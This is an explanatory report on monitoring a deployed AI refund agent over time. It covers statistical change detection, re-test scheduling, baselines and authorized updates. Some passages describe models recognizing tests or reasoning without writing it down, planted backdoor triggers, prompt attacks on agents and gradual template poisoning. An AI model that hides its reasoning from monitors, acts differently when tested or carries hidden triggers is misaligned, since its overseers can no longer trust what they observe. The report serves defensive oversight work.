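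A tester can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes the test, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. A model that can reason without writing could recognize a test without mentioning it, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

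The retailer can partly avoid the problem by auditing real conversations. If staff check a random sample of 300 requests for forbidden refunds and find that the agent refused them all, its failure rate on such requests during that period was probably below about 1 percent. This estimate holds whether or not the agent can recognize a scripted test. However, the audit takes staff time and finds failures only after they have cost money.

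### Triggers that no test contains

Some failures appear only when a particular input or condition triggers them. Someone may have planted the trigger by tampering with the training data, or it may be accidental. The Claude Code fault that affected only sessions left idle for over an hour had an accidental trigger in the scaffold.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a trigger. A random test of 400 conversations has a 0.4 percent chance of including it, but an agent that handles 5,000 conversations a day will encounter it about every 20 days. If an attacker chose the trigger, it may never appear by chance. Chu found a gap in benchmarks for attacks across sessions, and this gap also includes dormant triggers.

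Testers may find accidental triggers by varying conditions such as dates, delays, languages and document types. To guard against planted triggers, the retailer has to rely more on knowing where its model came from and on limiting what the agent can do.

### What monitoring internal activity adds

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading an input and producing an answer. Monitoring them might show that the model is treating a conversation as a test, or is planning something it hasn't written down. Lindsey says investigations of unwanted behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its text may not reveal.

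Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of alarms is weak evidence of safety. The retailer can't inspect activations through an endpoint, but it could ask the provider whether such a monitor was running during the certification tests and whether anyone had validated it on the current version of the model.

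### A proof about guardrails

Better tests and monitors would reduce these problems, but Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden requests) can stop every harmful prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

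The proof first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some forbidden prompt. A simple program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, and print that prompt. The program needs little more than a fixed set of instructions and the number n, and even an n of one million takes only 20 bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. But the proof was that no program that short can print the prompt, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never prove the statement, although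 it is true.

A second version of the proof covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrail, but the proof doesn't fully establish this. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and the proof doesn't link that length to whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that refuses every prompt stops all the harmful ones, so the conclusion can apply only to systems that must also accept useful requests. Better evidence that harmful prompts get through in practice comes from experiments Vassilev cites, in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

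Vassilev works at NIST, and the paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In June, NIST announced that it supports moving AI security from a "one and done" model to continuous monitoring and updates. It recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

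The theorem doesn't show how often guardrails fail or how to find a prompt that defeats them. The retailer therefore can't use it to determine whether its agent's failure rate is 0.1 or 10 percent. The theorem also doesn't conflict with a certification that the failure rate is below some limit on a stated set of tests.

### Claims that a tester can still support

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a more precise result about a gatekeeper that checks an AI agent's programs before they run. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it does something forbidden. But no method can confirm that every safe program is safe, because some would have to run forever before anyone could be sure.

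One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a violation, but a longer run might still produce one.

Random programs were much easier to judge. Only 1.6 percent of the 2.2 million tested were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But every checker that saved time by not running programs to the limit was wrong about the program written to defeat it. The retailer's random tests may similarly show a lot about how the model behaves with ordinary customers and very little about how it behaves with a determined attacker.

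These results still allow guarantees about narrower claims. If the question is only what a program does within a time limit, a checker can always answer correctly, but in the worst case it needs about as long as running the program to the limit. A gatekeeper can also accept only simple programs that it can prove safe, which means rejecting some safe ones. Or it can let a program run and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it.

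The retailer could use the last two approaches for refunds. The agent could issue a refund automatically only if the order system lists the parcel as lost or returned, and pass all other requests to staff. Some honest customers would have to wait, but people could no longer get a refund with a persuasive message alone.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The agent grants at most 1 percent of forbidden refunds in conversations like these | A large enough random sample and a reliable grader |
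| The new version's failure rate is less than 1 point higher | A non-inferiority test on both versions |
| The agent issued no refund above $50 this month | A complete log of payments |
| The agent can't issue a refund above $50 | A limit in the refund tool's code, and proof that the agent has no other way to pay |
| The agent will refuse every forbidden refund, whatever a customer writes | No finite set of test conversations |

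A $50 cap on each refund doesn't stop the agent from issuing 100 of them, so the retailer's code also needs to cap the daily total. If that cap is $2,000, no prompt can make the agent pay out more than that in a day through the tool, as long as the code enforcing the cap is correct and the agent can't change it.

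## How often to check

A daily cap limits how much money a faulty agent can lose in one day, but the losses continue until someone finds the fault. When the retailer decides how often to check, it has to weigh the harm that builds up between checks against the cost of unnecessary tests and false alarms.

### Checks after a change and checks by the clock

Some checks are triggered by a known change. When the retailer edits a prompt, adds a tool or learns that its provider will retire a model, it can test the new configuration and fix any faults before customers use it.

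Scheduled checks run whether or not anyone suspects a change, so they can also catch an unannounced change at the endpoint, but only after it has begun to affect customers. A scheduled check that uses a fixed set of probes may reveal a new filter, but only regular audits of real conversations will reveal new customer tactics such as the forged courier letters.

### Delay and false alarms

According to *Performance evaluation of continuous authentication systems* (Bours and Mondal, 2015), most authentication described as continuous is actually periodic. The paper recommends reporting how many actions an impostor completes before detection and how many a genuine user completes before being wrongly locked out. *Continuous authentication using mouse dynamics* (Mondal and Bours, 2013) had already measured this for 49 users. Impostors completed an average of 94 mouse actions before detection, and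 the system never locked out a genuine user during a full session, though it might have done so in a longer one.

For a deployed model, the equivalents are the number of requests it serves between a harmful change and the alarm (the detection delay) and the service time between false alarms. Suppose the model serves N requests between checks. Each check misses a harmful change with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability f:

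requests served after a harmful change = N × [1/(1 − m) − ½]

requests served between false alarms = N/f

Shadman and colleagues give the same formulas for keystrokes, but without the ½, because they count an impostor's actions from the start of a block. The ½ is needed here because a model can change at any moment between two checks, on average halfway through the interval.

The table applies the formulas to the retailer's 5,000 pressured refund requests a day, assuming that m is 20 percent and f is 1 percent.

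| Schedule | Requests served after a harmful change | Service time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3,750 | 100 days |
| Hourly | 156 | About 4 days |

If the change raises the rate of forbidden refunds by 1 percentage point, the agent grants about 38 extra refunds before a daily check catches it, and fewer than two before an hourly check does. These figures include only refunds granted before the alarm, so hourly checks lose much of their advantage if nobody reads alarms until the next morning.

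### Misses that repeat

The first formula assumes that each check's chance of catching the change is independent of the other checks. *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (Eberz, 2018) explains why this can be badly wrong. A miss rate of 10 percent may mean that every intruder escapes one check in ten, or that one intruder in ten always escapes. After five checks, the share of intruders still undetected is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Eberz calls the second kind of miss a systematic error. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (Eberz and colleagues, 2017) found that such errors were very common across 16 datasets.

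Eberz measures how unevenly misses are spread across intruders with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all intruders escape detection equally often and approaches 1 if a few account for all the misses. In one eye-movement dataset, adding pupil diameter as a feature cut the equal error rate from 19.8 to 6.9 percent but raised the Gini coefficient from 0.77 to 0.92. Eberz concludes that a feature can lower the average error and still make a system less secure.

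That can happen, but this dataset is a poor example of it. When Eberz included pupil data, the share of user-intruder pairs in which the system accepted every intruder sample fell from 9 to 2 percent. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the misses are spread, not how many intruders always escape detection, so a tester should count those intruders directly.

Checks on models can also miss changes systematically. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without affecting the first token. A probe that reads only the first token would miss this change no matter how often the retailer sent it.

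The retailer can look for such gaps by making harmful changes to a test copy of its agent, such as deleting the refund policy or replacing the model. If its checks fail to detect two of 20 changes, the retailer needs a different kind of check for those two.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Frequent checks also multiply false alarms. If nothing changes, an hourly test at the 1 percent level gives about 88 a year:

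24 × 365 × 0.01 = 87.6

If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first week is 82 percent. At the B3IT study's rate of about 2.4 real changes per endpoint per year, about 97 percent of the retailer's alarms would be false even if the test caught every change.

The retailer would have to run each hourly test at a significance level of about 0.011 percent to get only one false alarm a year. A permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't measure a p-value that small, so the software would need tens of thousands of splits. A test this strict would also miss small changes that a series of weaker signals could reveal.

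### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that adds up weak signals. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying it on log probabilities, but it also suits an audit of refunds. Suppose staff review 100 real requests for forbidden refunds every day. The retailer accepts a failure rate of 1 percent and wants to detect a rise to 3 percent. After each request, the software updates a running total C:

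C = max(0, previous C + x)

If the agent granted the refund, x is ln(3/1), or 1.10. If it refused, x is ln(97/99), or −0.02. A day with one failure in 100 requests would lower the total by about 0.9, and a day with three would raise it by about 1.3.

The software resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Without this reset, 200 good days would leave the total at about −184, and the agent would have to fail at the higher rate for about 140 days to bring it back to zero. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) similarly explains that starting afresh at each observation keeps a late change from having to overcome all the earlier evidence.

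The alarm threshold comes from the theory of e-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative score whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a $1 bet at fair or unfavorable odds. A gambler who starts with $1 and keeps reinvesting it in such bets has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. A tester can therefore check the total after every bet and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

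Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply this to a regulator that wants to keep checking a model it has certified. The test sends each prompt to both the certified model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers for a behavior such as toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier rounds, bets on which scores are typical of which model. After each prompt, the software multiplies the regulator's wealth by:

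S = [1 + φ(certified model's score) − φ(current model's score)] / e^ε

Here ε is the amount of change the regulator will tolerate. Suppose ε is 0 and φ gives 0.2 for the certified model's score and −0.1 for the current model's. Then S is 1.3, and twelve such results in a row would take the wealth from 1 to 23, past the alarm threshold of 20.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of the Llama model almost 80 percent of the time. It flagged unchanged models less than 5 percent of the time.

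Monitoring that continues for years needs a different guarantee, because almost any detector eventually gives a false alarm. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) evaluates change detectors by average detection delay and average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm. In continuous authentication, the corresponding measures are the average number of actions an impostor takes before being detected and the average number a genuine user takes before a false alarm.

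*E-detectors* (2022) extends e-values to this setting. An e-detector in effect starts a new bet at every observation and pools the evidence from all the bets. If it raises an alarm when the evidence reaches b, its average run length is at least b observations. CUSUM is a special case in which C is the logarithm of the evidence. To average at least a year between false alarms, the retailer sets b to 36,500 requests, so the alarm sounds when C reaches ln(36,500), or 10.5. After a rise to 3 percent, C gains about 1.3 a day and reaches 10.5 in about eight days.

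A detector can have a long average run length and still often give false alarms early. For example, a detector that gives a false alarm on the first day half the time, and after two years otherwise, has an average run length of about one year. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that e-detectors can't reach a long average this way. Their chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. For the retailer's audit, that limit is about 8 percent for the first 30 days.

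### When every check uses the same baseline

Richter and colleagues collect new responses from the certified model for every prompt. The retailer can't do this once its provider has changed or retired the model, so it compares every check with the same January recording.

Suppose a probe has two equally likely answers, but the 50 January answers happen to include 30 of one and 20 of the other. About one baseline in five is at least this uneven. Every later check then seems to show a slight change although nothing has changed, and analyzing the checks as if they were independent means counting the same chance imbalance each time. If the next 1,000 answers split evenly, a test based on a true rate of 60 percent would show a difference of more than six standard deviations.

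Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculated the effect on Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms. Each p-value comes from ranking one new observation among the baseline ones. In large samples, a test at the 5 percent level has an actual false-alarm rate of:

P(Z > 1.645/√(1 + γ))

Z is a standard normal variable and γ is the number of new observations divided by the number in the baseline. If γ is 0.1, the rate is 5.8 percent, which is tolerable. If γ is 3, the rate is 20.5 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as new observations accumulate. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a correction that raises the threshold from about 658 to 716 for 300 new observations and a baseline of 100.

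E-values don't automatically solve the problem. Suppose all checks share a baseline that, depending on luck, makes their e-values all 2 or all 0, with equal probability. Each e-value has an expected value of 1, the most allowed. But the product of two of them is either 4 or 0, with an expected value of 2, so it is not an e-value. Their average is still either 2 or 0, with an expected value of 1, so it remains valid.

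| Way of combining checks | Valid with one shared baseline? |
|---|---|
| Fisher's method | Only with the corrected threshold, and in large samples |
| Multiplying e-values | Not in general; *E-values* (2019) proves it for independent ones |
| Averaging e-values | Yes; *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) describes the average as essentially the best symmetric rule for any dependence |
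| A stricter level for each check | Yes, since expected false alarms add up whether or not the checks are independent |

To look at the average after every check, the retailer should fix the number of checks in advance. For 30 checks, it adds one-thirtieth of each e-value to a running sum. The sum can only grow and its expected final value is at most 1, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. This method is less sensitive, because a single check would need an e-value of 600 to raise the alarm by itself.

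Stability Monitor, a system by Leshin and colleagues, also accumulates evidence of change from a single baseline, using e-values. It eventually detected a small temperature change, which shows the benefit of accumulating evidence. But if the baseline sample happened to be unrepresentative, the evidence could rise in the same slow way even if the model hadn't changed.

Even a valid rule controls the false alarm rate only on average across baselines, so a retailer whose baseline recording happens to be unrepresentative may get far more false alarms than average. Recording a larger baseline over several days reduces this risk. The refund audit avoids the problem because it compares failures with a fixed limit of 1 percent rather than a recorded baseline.

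### Calculating the interval

A full re-test costs too much to run every hour. Suppose each one costs c dollars, harmful changes arrive at a rate of λ per day, and each does h dollars of harm a day until a re-test finds it. If the retailer re-tests every τ days, a change goes unnoticed for τ/2 days on average. The average daily cost is:

cost = c/τ + λhτ/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/τ² + λh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

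τ = √(2c/(λh))

The eight lasting changes that Chauvin and colleagues found with B3IT amount to one per 152 endpoint-days:

53 × 23 / 8 ≈ 152

Suppose a re-test costs $500 and a harmful change causes 50 extra forbidden refunds a day at $20 each, so h is $1,000. Then:

τ = √(2 × 500 × 152 / 1,000) ≈ 12 days

At this interval, testing and harm each cost about $41 a day. The exact interval matters little, since halving or doubling it raises the total cost by only 25 percent. The harm matters more:

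| Harm per day, h | Best interval | Re-testing cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 123 days | $1,500 |
| $100 | 39 days | $4,700 |
| $1,000 | 12 days | $15,000 |
| $10,000 | 4 days | $47,000 |
| $100,000 | 1.2 days | $148,000 |

A hundredfold increase in harm shortens the interval only tenfold. If a re-test takes three days, the last row isn't practical. An operator facing that much harm should limit what the agent can do instead of relying on faster tests. For example, a $2,000 daily cap on refunds keeps h at or below $2,000, so the best interval is about nine days or more.

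### How far to trust the formula

The rate of change is the weakest input. It is estimated from only eight events, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one change in 77 days to one in 353, which gives a best re-test interval of 9 to 19 days. The longer log-probability study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which gives 21 days. Its rates varied from 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks to none at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years. OpenAI's record is still consistent with a rate of about 0.4 a year, which gives a re-test every month, whereas using a rate of zero in the formula would mean never re-testing.

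Many detected changes are also harmless. If only one in ten does any damage, the best interval lengthens from 12 to 39 days.

The formula also assumes that a re-test catches every harmful change. The retailer's 400-conversation test has only about a 21 percent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 2 percent. If each re-test independently had that chance, the best interval would be about four days, and a harmful change would still last 18 days on average. If the test systematically misses a certain kind of change, no re-testing interval will catch it.

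Another assumption is that harm continues at a steady rate until the re-test. A 16-hour fault like Grok's would usually end before the next re-test, because a test every 12 days would have about a 5 percent chance of running during the fault. But if customers share a trick for getting refunds, daily harm grows and the retailer should test sooner.

For cheap probes, false alarms can cost more than the requests. If an alarm leads to $500 of investigation and the probe has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, each check costs about $5 on average, even though its tokens cost a fraction of a cent. With c at $5, the best interval is 1.2 days. Hourly probes therefore make sense only with a much stricter threshold or a cheap first response, such as automatically repeating the probe.

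### A layered schedule

Using cheap checks to trigger deeper ones, as Chauvin and colleagues propose, also lets the retailer run scheduled re-tests less often. If daily and hourly probes catch four-fifths of harmful changes, the remaining changes occur on average once every 762 days, and the best interval between re-tests rises to about four weeks.

| Check | When | What it is there to catch | Approximate cost per year |
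|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the full prompt and tool versions with the configuration record | Every conversation | Missing policies and unrecorded edits | Computing time only |
| B3IT probes sent to the endpoint | Hourly | Silent changes by the provider | $2.20 |
| 250 short answers from the complete agent | Daily | Changes in the agent's own software, or in more than the first token | $880 |
| Staff audit of 100 real refund requests, with CUSUM | Daily | New customer tactics and failures that scripted tests miss | $18,000 |
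| Full safety re-test | Every four weeks | Harmful changes that the probes miss | $6,500 |
| Full safety re-test | Before a known change takes effect, or after an alarm nobody can explain | Harm from that change | $500 each |

The B3IT price assumes GPT-4.1 rates. On the 53 endpoints in the study, which were mostly cheaper, hourly monitoring would average $0.52 a year, plus less than a cent to set up. The price of the daily answers is based on the published cost of Model Equality Testing, which comes to about $61 a year for 250 answers a day. Sending a 3,000-token system prompt with every request adds about $820 a year. The audit figure assumes a reviewer paid $30 an hour needs one minute per request.

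Even cheap monitoring can be too expensive for someone with no money at stake. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. For the retailer, that would be a tenth of the cost of the audit.

The probes should run at random times within each hour, and the daily checks should cover both busy and quiet periods, since some faults appear only under load. A full re-test after a known change restarts the four-week interval, provided it covers the whole configuration. A law or company policy may also require a shorter interval than the one the formula gives.

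Since the audit costs the most, the retailer might consider cutting it to 50 requests a day. With the threshold adjusted to keep false alarms at one a year, detecting a rise to 3 percent would take about 15 days instead of eight. Such a rise costs $2,000 a day in forbidden refunds, so the extra week would cost $14,000. The smaller audit saves about $9,100 a year, so the cut saves money overall only if rises that the other checks miss happen less often than about once every 18 months.

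## Updating the baseline without accepting slow deterioration

Each check compares the agent with a baseline, and the retailer can't use January's forever. If the retailer deliberately changes the agent's writing style, a fingerprint from January will raise an alarm at every later check. Replacing the baseline stops the alarms, but the monitor then treats whatever the agent does now as normal.

The same dilemma arises in biometric systems. If the template is fixed, the system eventually rejects a user whose habits change. Updating the template from accepted sessions keeps it current, but if an intruder is accepted, the update can incorporate the intruder's habits too.

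### Retraining when confidence falls

SmarterYou recognizes a phone's owner from the motion sensors in the phone and a smartwatch. Every six seconds it calculates a confidence score, which is usually negative for an intruder and positive for the owner. If the score stays positive but below 0.2 for a sustained period, the system retrains on recent data, on the assumption that the owner's habits have changed.

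In *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning*, Lee and Lee (2017) tested the system on 35 people and showed the retraining for one of them. This user's score fell slowly for a week, stayed below 0.2 for a while, and was back to normal from the eighth day. Lee and Lee argue that an intruder couldn't trigger retraining because the system would lock them out first. When volunteers imitated the owner from a video, the system detected 90 percent of them within 6 seconds and all of them within 18.

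This is good evidence against most strangers, but the rule retrains on the sessions in which the user's identity is least certain. Someone who moves enough like the owner to keep scoring 0.1 would stay logged in, and their movements would eventually become part of the template. Lee and Lee also calculate that an intruder has only a 0.002 percent chance of passing three checks in a row. That figure assumes the checks are independent, but Eberz found that the same few intruders often account for most of the misses.

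### Limiting how far a template can move

The login system in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* restricts what can change. Its data come from 133 people who typed the same password over 110 days, during which two-thirds of them changed their timing significantly. Most of the neural network stays frozen, and only a small adapter with 512 parameters changes. The system keeps ten versions of the adapter and scores each one:

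score = separation − λ × distance from the anchor

Separation measures how much better the adapter matches the genuine user than impostors. The anchor is a reference adapter, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. An adapter can therefore move far from the anchor only if it separates the genuine user from impostors much better.

Ten rounds of selection cut the equal error rate from 8.82 to 3.77 percent. Some of that improvement may come from better tuning rather than following drift, because the error rate of a simple fixed method stayed at about 18.5 percent over 90 days. The anchor is also supposed to stop an impostor who gradually shifts the template, but the experiments included only impostors who did not try to imitate anyone.

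### Poisoning a template gradually

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed that gradual attacks can work against face recognition that adds a new image to the template after each successful login. The attacker presents a series of altered appearances, each close enough to the current template to pass. Every accepted image moves the template slightly toward the attacker's own face, until the system accepts the attacker undisguised.

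Attackers who knew the recognition network succeeded in over 70 percent of cases with fewer than ten attempts. Attackers who had to prepare on a different network succeeded in about 15 percent. The system went on accepting the owner almost as often as before, so the owner had no reason to enroll again. An earlier defense, which resets the template when the system starts rejecting the owner, would probably have missed the attack.

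The defense that Lovisotto and colleagues propose checks whether successive updates pull the template in the same direction. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the template's center and two consecutive new images, the system calculates:

cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

The result is 1 if both images shift the template in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. Ordinary variation tends to shift the template in scattered directions, while poisoned images keep shifting it toward the attacker's face. The check detected over 99 percent of attacks by the time the second poisoned image arrived, and the system then removed the images from the template.

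Legitimate changes can also move in a consistent direction. The detector's equal error rate was about 7 percent for most kinds of change but up to 14 percent for glasses, because sunglasses shift every image in a similar way. At that setting, the system would wrongly flag about one in seven updates from a user who had started wearing sunglasses.

A system can instead require separate proof of identity before it updates the template, as Windows Hello does with a PIN or password. This works because the PIN doesn't depend on the face. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a new safety test.

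### How a monitor loses its starting point

Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor makes the newest fingerprint its baseline after each change it detects. Its log records when an endpoint changed, but not how far the endpoint now is from its certified state. Ten small changes could cancel out or add up to a large one. Since the monitor stores old fingerprints and always uses the same prompts, its operator could measure this distance by also comparing each new fingerprint with the original.

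Other monitoring methods compare each version only with the one before it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or escalating to a person. If each of twelve updates changes the outcome for 2 percent of requests, the last version could differ from the first on 0 to 24 percent of requests. *RADE* also recommends a persistent set of regression tests, which would let an operator compare the last version directly with the first.

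A longer time window helps only partly. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, looks for slow decline by comparing the average quality score of the last 7 days with that of the last 30. It issues a warning if the gap reaches 1 point. On average, the data in the longer window are 11.5 days older, so a steady decline of 0.08 points a day produces a gap of:

11.5 × 0.08 = 0.92

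This comparison would never trigger a warning, even though the score would fall by almost 5 points in two months, because both windows move forward with the decline.

### Twelve acceptable updates

Suppose the retailer also tests how often its agent handles ordinary requests correctly, and the January pass rate is 95 percent. The retailer updates the agent every month and accepts an update if the pass rate is no more than 2 points below the previous version's. Each update has a sensible purpose, such as a shorter prompt or a lower bill, but costs 1 point:

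95 − (12 × 1) = 83

| Update | Pass rate | Loss since the previous version | Loss since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1 point: pass | 1 point: pass |
| 2 | 93% | 1 point: pass | 2 points: pass |
| 3 | 92% | 1 point: pass | 3 points: fail |
| 6 | 89% | 1 point: pass | 6 points: fail |
| 12 | 83% | 1 point: pass | 12 points: fail |

The agent passes every monthly check, but its failure rate rises from 5 to 17 percent. If the retailer had applied the same tolerance to the total increase since January, it would have stopped the third update.

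The table treats the pass rates as exact, but in practice the monthly losses would be hard to detect. Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 percent with 80 percent power takes about 8,100 conversations per version, while detecting a fall from 95 to 83 percent takes about 100. A test far too small to detect any single month's loss can therefore detect the accumulated loss when the comparison is with January.

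The direction of the changes is another clue, as it is with poisoned templates. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the true pass rate, the chance of twelve falls in a row would be 1 in 4,096.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. In simulations, bio-creep was frequent under simple policies that don't control errors across repeated tests, such as comparing each update with the currently approved version or with the version regulators first approved.

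Comparing every update with the original is therefore not enough. If the retailer's agent improved from 95 to 98 percent, a rule that compared updates only with the January version would let the next update drop it to 93. Repeated submissions also make it more likely that a bad update is approved. If a test wrongly approves 5 percent of bad updates, a manufacturer that submits 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. The policies that worked in the simulations limited bad approvals over the whole series of tests and still approved most of the useful updates that the simple policies did. These simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stayed the same.

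### Two baselines and a sign-off

The retailer can avoid slow deterioration by keeping two baselines:

| | Rolling baseline | Frozen certified baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | The latest accepted fingerprint and test results | The test results, full conversations and configuration record from certification |
| What it is for | Detecting a new change | Limiting the total change |
| When the retailer replaces it | After explaining an alarm and passing the re-test | After a full re-test and an authorized sign-off |

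The frozen comparison should focus on behavior that the certification covers, such as forbidden refunds. After a harmless change of style, the agent's fingerprint will always differ from January's, but its rate of forbidden refunds can still be compared with January's rate.

Someone other than the person who made the update should sign off, after seeing how the agent compares with both the old frozen baseline and the original pass threshold. The retailer should also keep the old baseline on file, because a later reviewer may need to trace the whole series of changes.

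No standard prescribes this arrangement. The closest proposal comes from Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, which deals with agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. An update must improve on the current version in at least one chosen respect. It must also stay within a non-inferiority margin ε of a fixed reference version on every protected ability. Before anyone replaces the reference, a "bridge test" must show that the new one is at most ρ worse than the old one. After K replacements, the loss since the original reference is limited to:

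total loss ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

Suppose ε is 2 points, and the retailer replaces its frozen baseline once a year with a tolerance of 1 point. After three replacements, the agent can be at most 2 + 3 = 5 points worse than it was originally. If the retailer replaced the baseline every month with a tolerance of 2 points, the limit after a year would be 26 points, which is too loose to be useful. The retailer should therefore also set a minimum pass rate, say 90 percent, that stays the same when the baseline changes.

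The formula keeps the total chance of error below a preset level however many tests the operator runs. Each new test gets a smaller share of the allowed error, and the tenth test gets a hundredth of the first one's share. This statistical guarantee requires the same measure and the same population of test cases throughout. Each update also needs a fresh sample, because developers who have seen the January conversations could tune an update to pass them. The retailer can write new conversations by the same method each time and keep the old ones as an additional regression test.

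Lonkar tested the rule only on simulated numbers, not on a real agent. In one set of 3,000 simulated series of updates, the grader overrated every update enough to make harmful ones look beneficial. A rule that relied on the grader alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. Lonkar's rule, which also checks the grader against a more trusted one, accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 samples per test, it rejected between a quarter and a half of the beneficial updates, depending on how biased the grader was.

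### Keeping the frozen baseline comparable

A frozen record of scores can become misleading because the people who give the scores may change their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compared the answers of two models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models. The average increase was 1.40 percentage points a month. If that trend lasted a year, an unchanged model would seem to get about 17 points worse, which is more than the real loss in the retailer's example.

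When the researchers subtracted the trend they measured on other unchanged models in the same months, the average increase fell to 0.19 points. The retailer can make a similar correction by saving January's full conversations and having staff regrade them in the same blind review as the current ones. This works even if the provider has retired the January model.

The frozen baseline is also useful after a rollback. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports that undoing a visible change to a self-modifying agent did not restore its earlier behavior. If the retailer restores an old prompt, it should compare the agent's behavior with the frozen baseline before assuming that the problem is gone.

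### Authorized succession

A sign-off is evidence that an update was authorized, which a behavioral match cannot show. He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, imagine two requests to install the same new version of an agent, one signed by an authorized person and the other by an unauthorized person. Testing the new version cannot distinguish the requests, because they differ in who signed them. A similarity test may also flag an authorized update because it changes the agent a lot.

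He and Yu propose a test that checks a record of each change, including who approved it, what evidence supports it, and whether the listed edits produce the new version. The test returns "valid", "invalid" or, if required evidence is missing, "indeterminate". They compared it with a check of how similar the words in the old and new records were, which accepted 144 of 240 invalid changes and rejected 51 of 240 legitimate ones. Their own test classified every case correctly, but the cases were synthetic and their labels came from the same kind of rules that the test applies. He and Yu did not move a real agent to a new model, and they note that an agent may behave differently on a new model even if its records are unchanged.

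They also prove that a guarantee survives a long series of updates if it is transitive, meaning that if it holds from version A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. One example is "No past event has disappeared from the log." A limit such as "The pass rate fell by no more than 2 points" isn't transitive, so twelve valid steps can add up to an unacceptable loss. Their proof doesn't rule out a series of authorized changes that gradually weakens the policy.

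*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that keep learning. It defines a robot's identity by a contract that lists the robot's purpose, powers and prohibitions, and uses a hash of the contract as the identifier. The robot can learn freely within the contract, but the operator must sign for wider powers, a new body or a new model supplier. For the retailer's agent, better wording would not need a signature, but raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 would.

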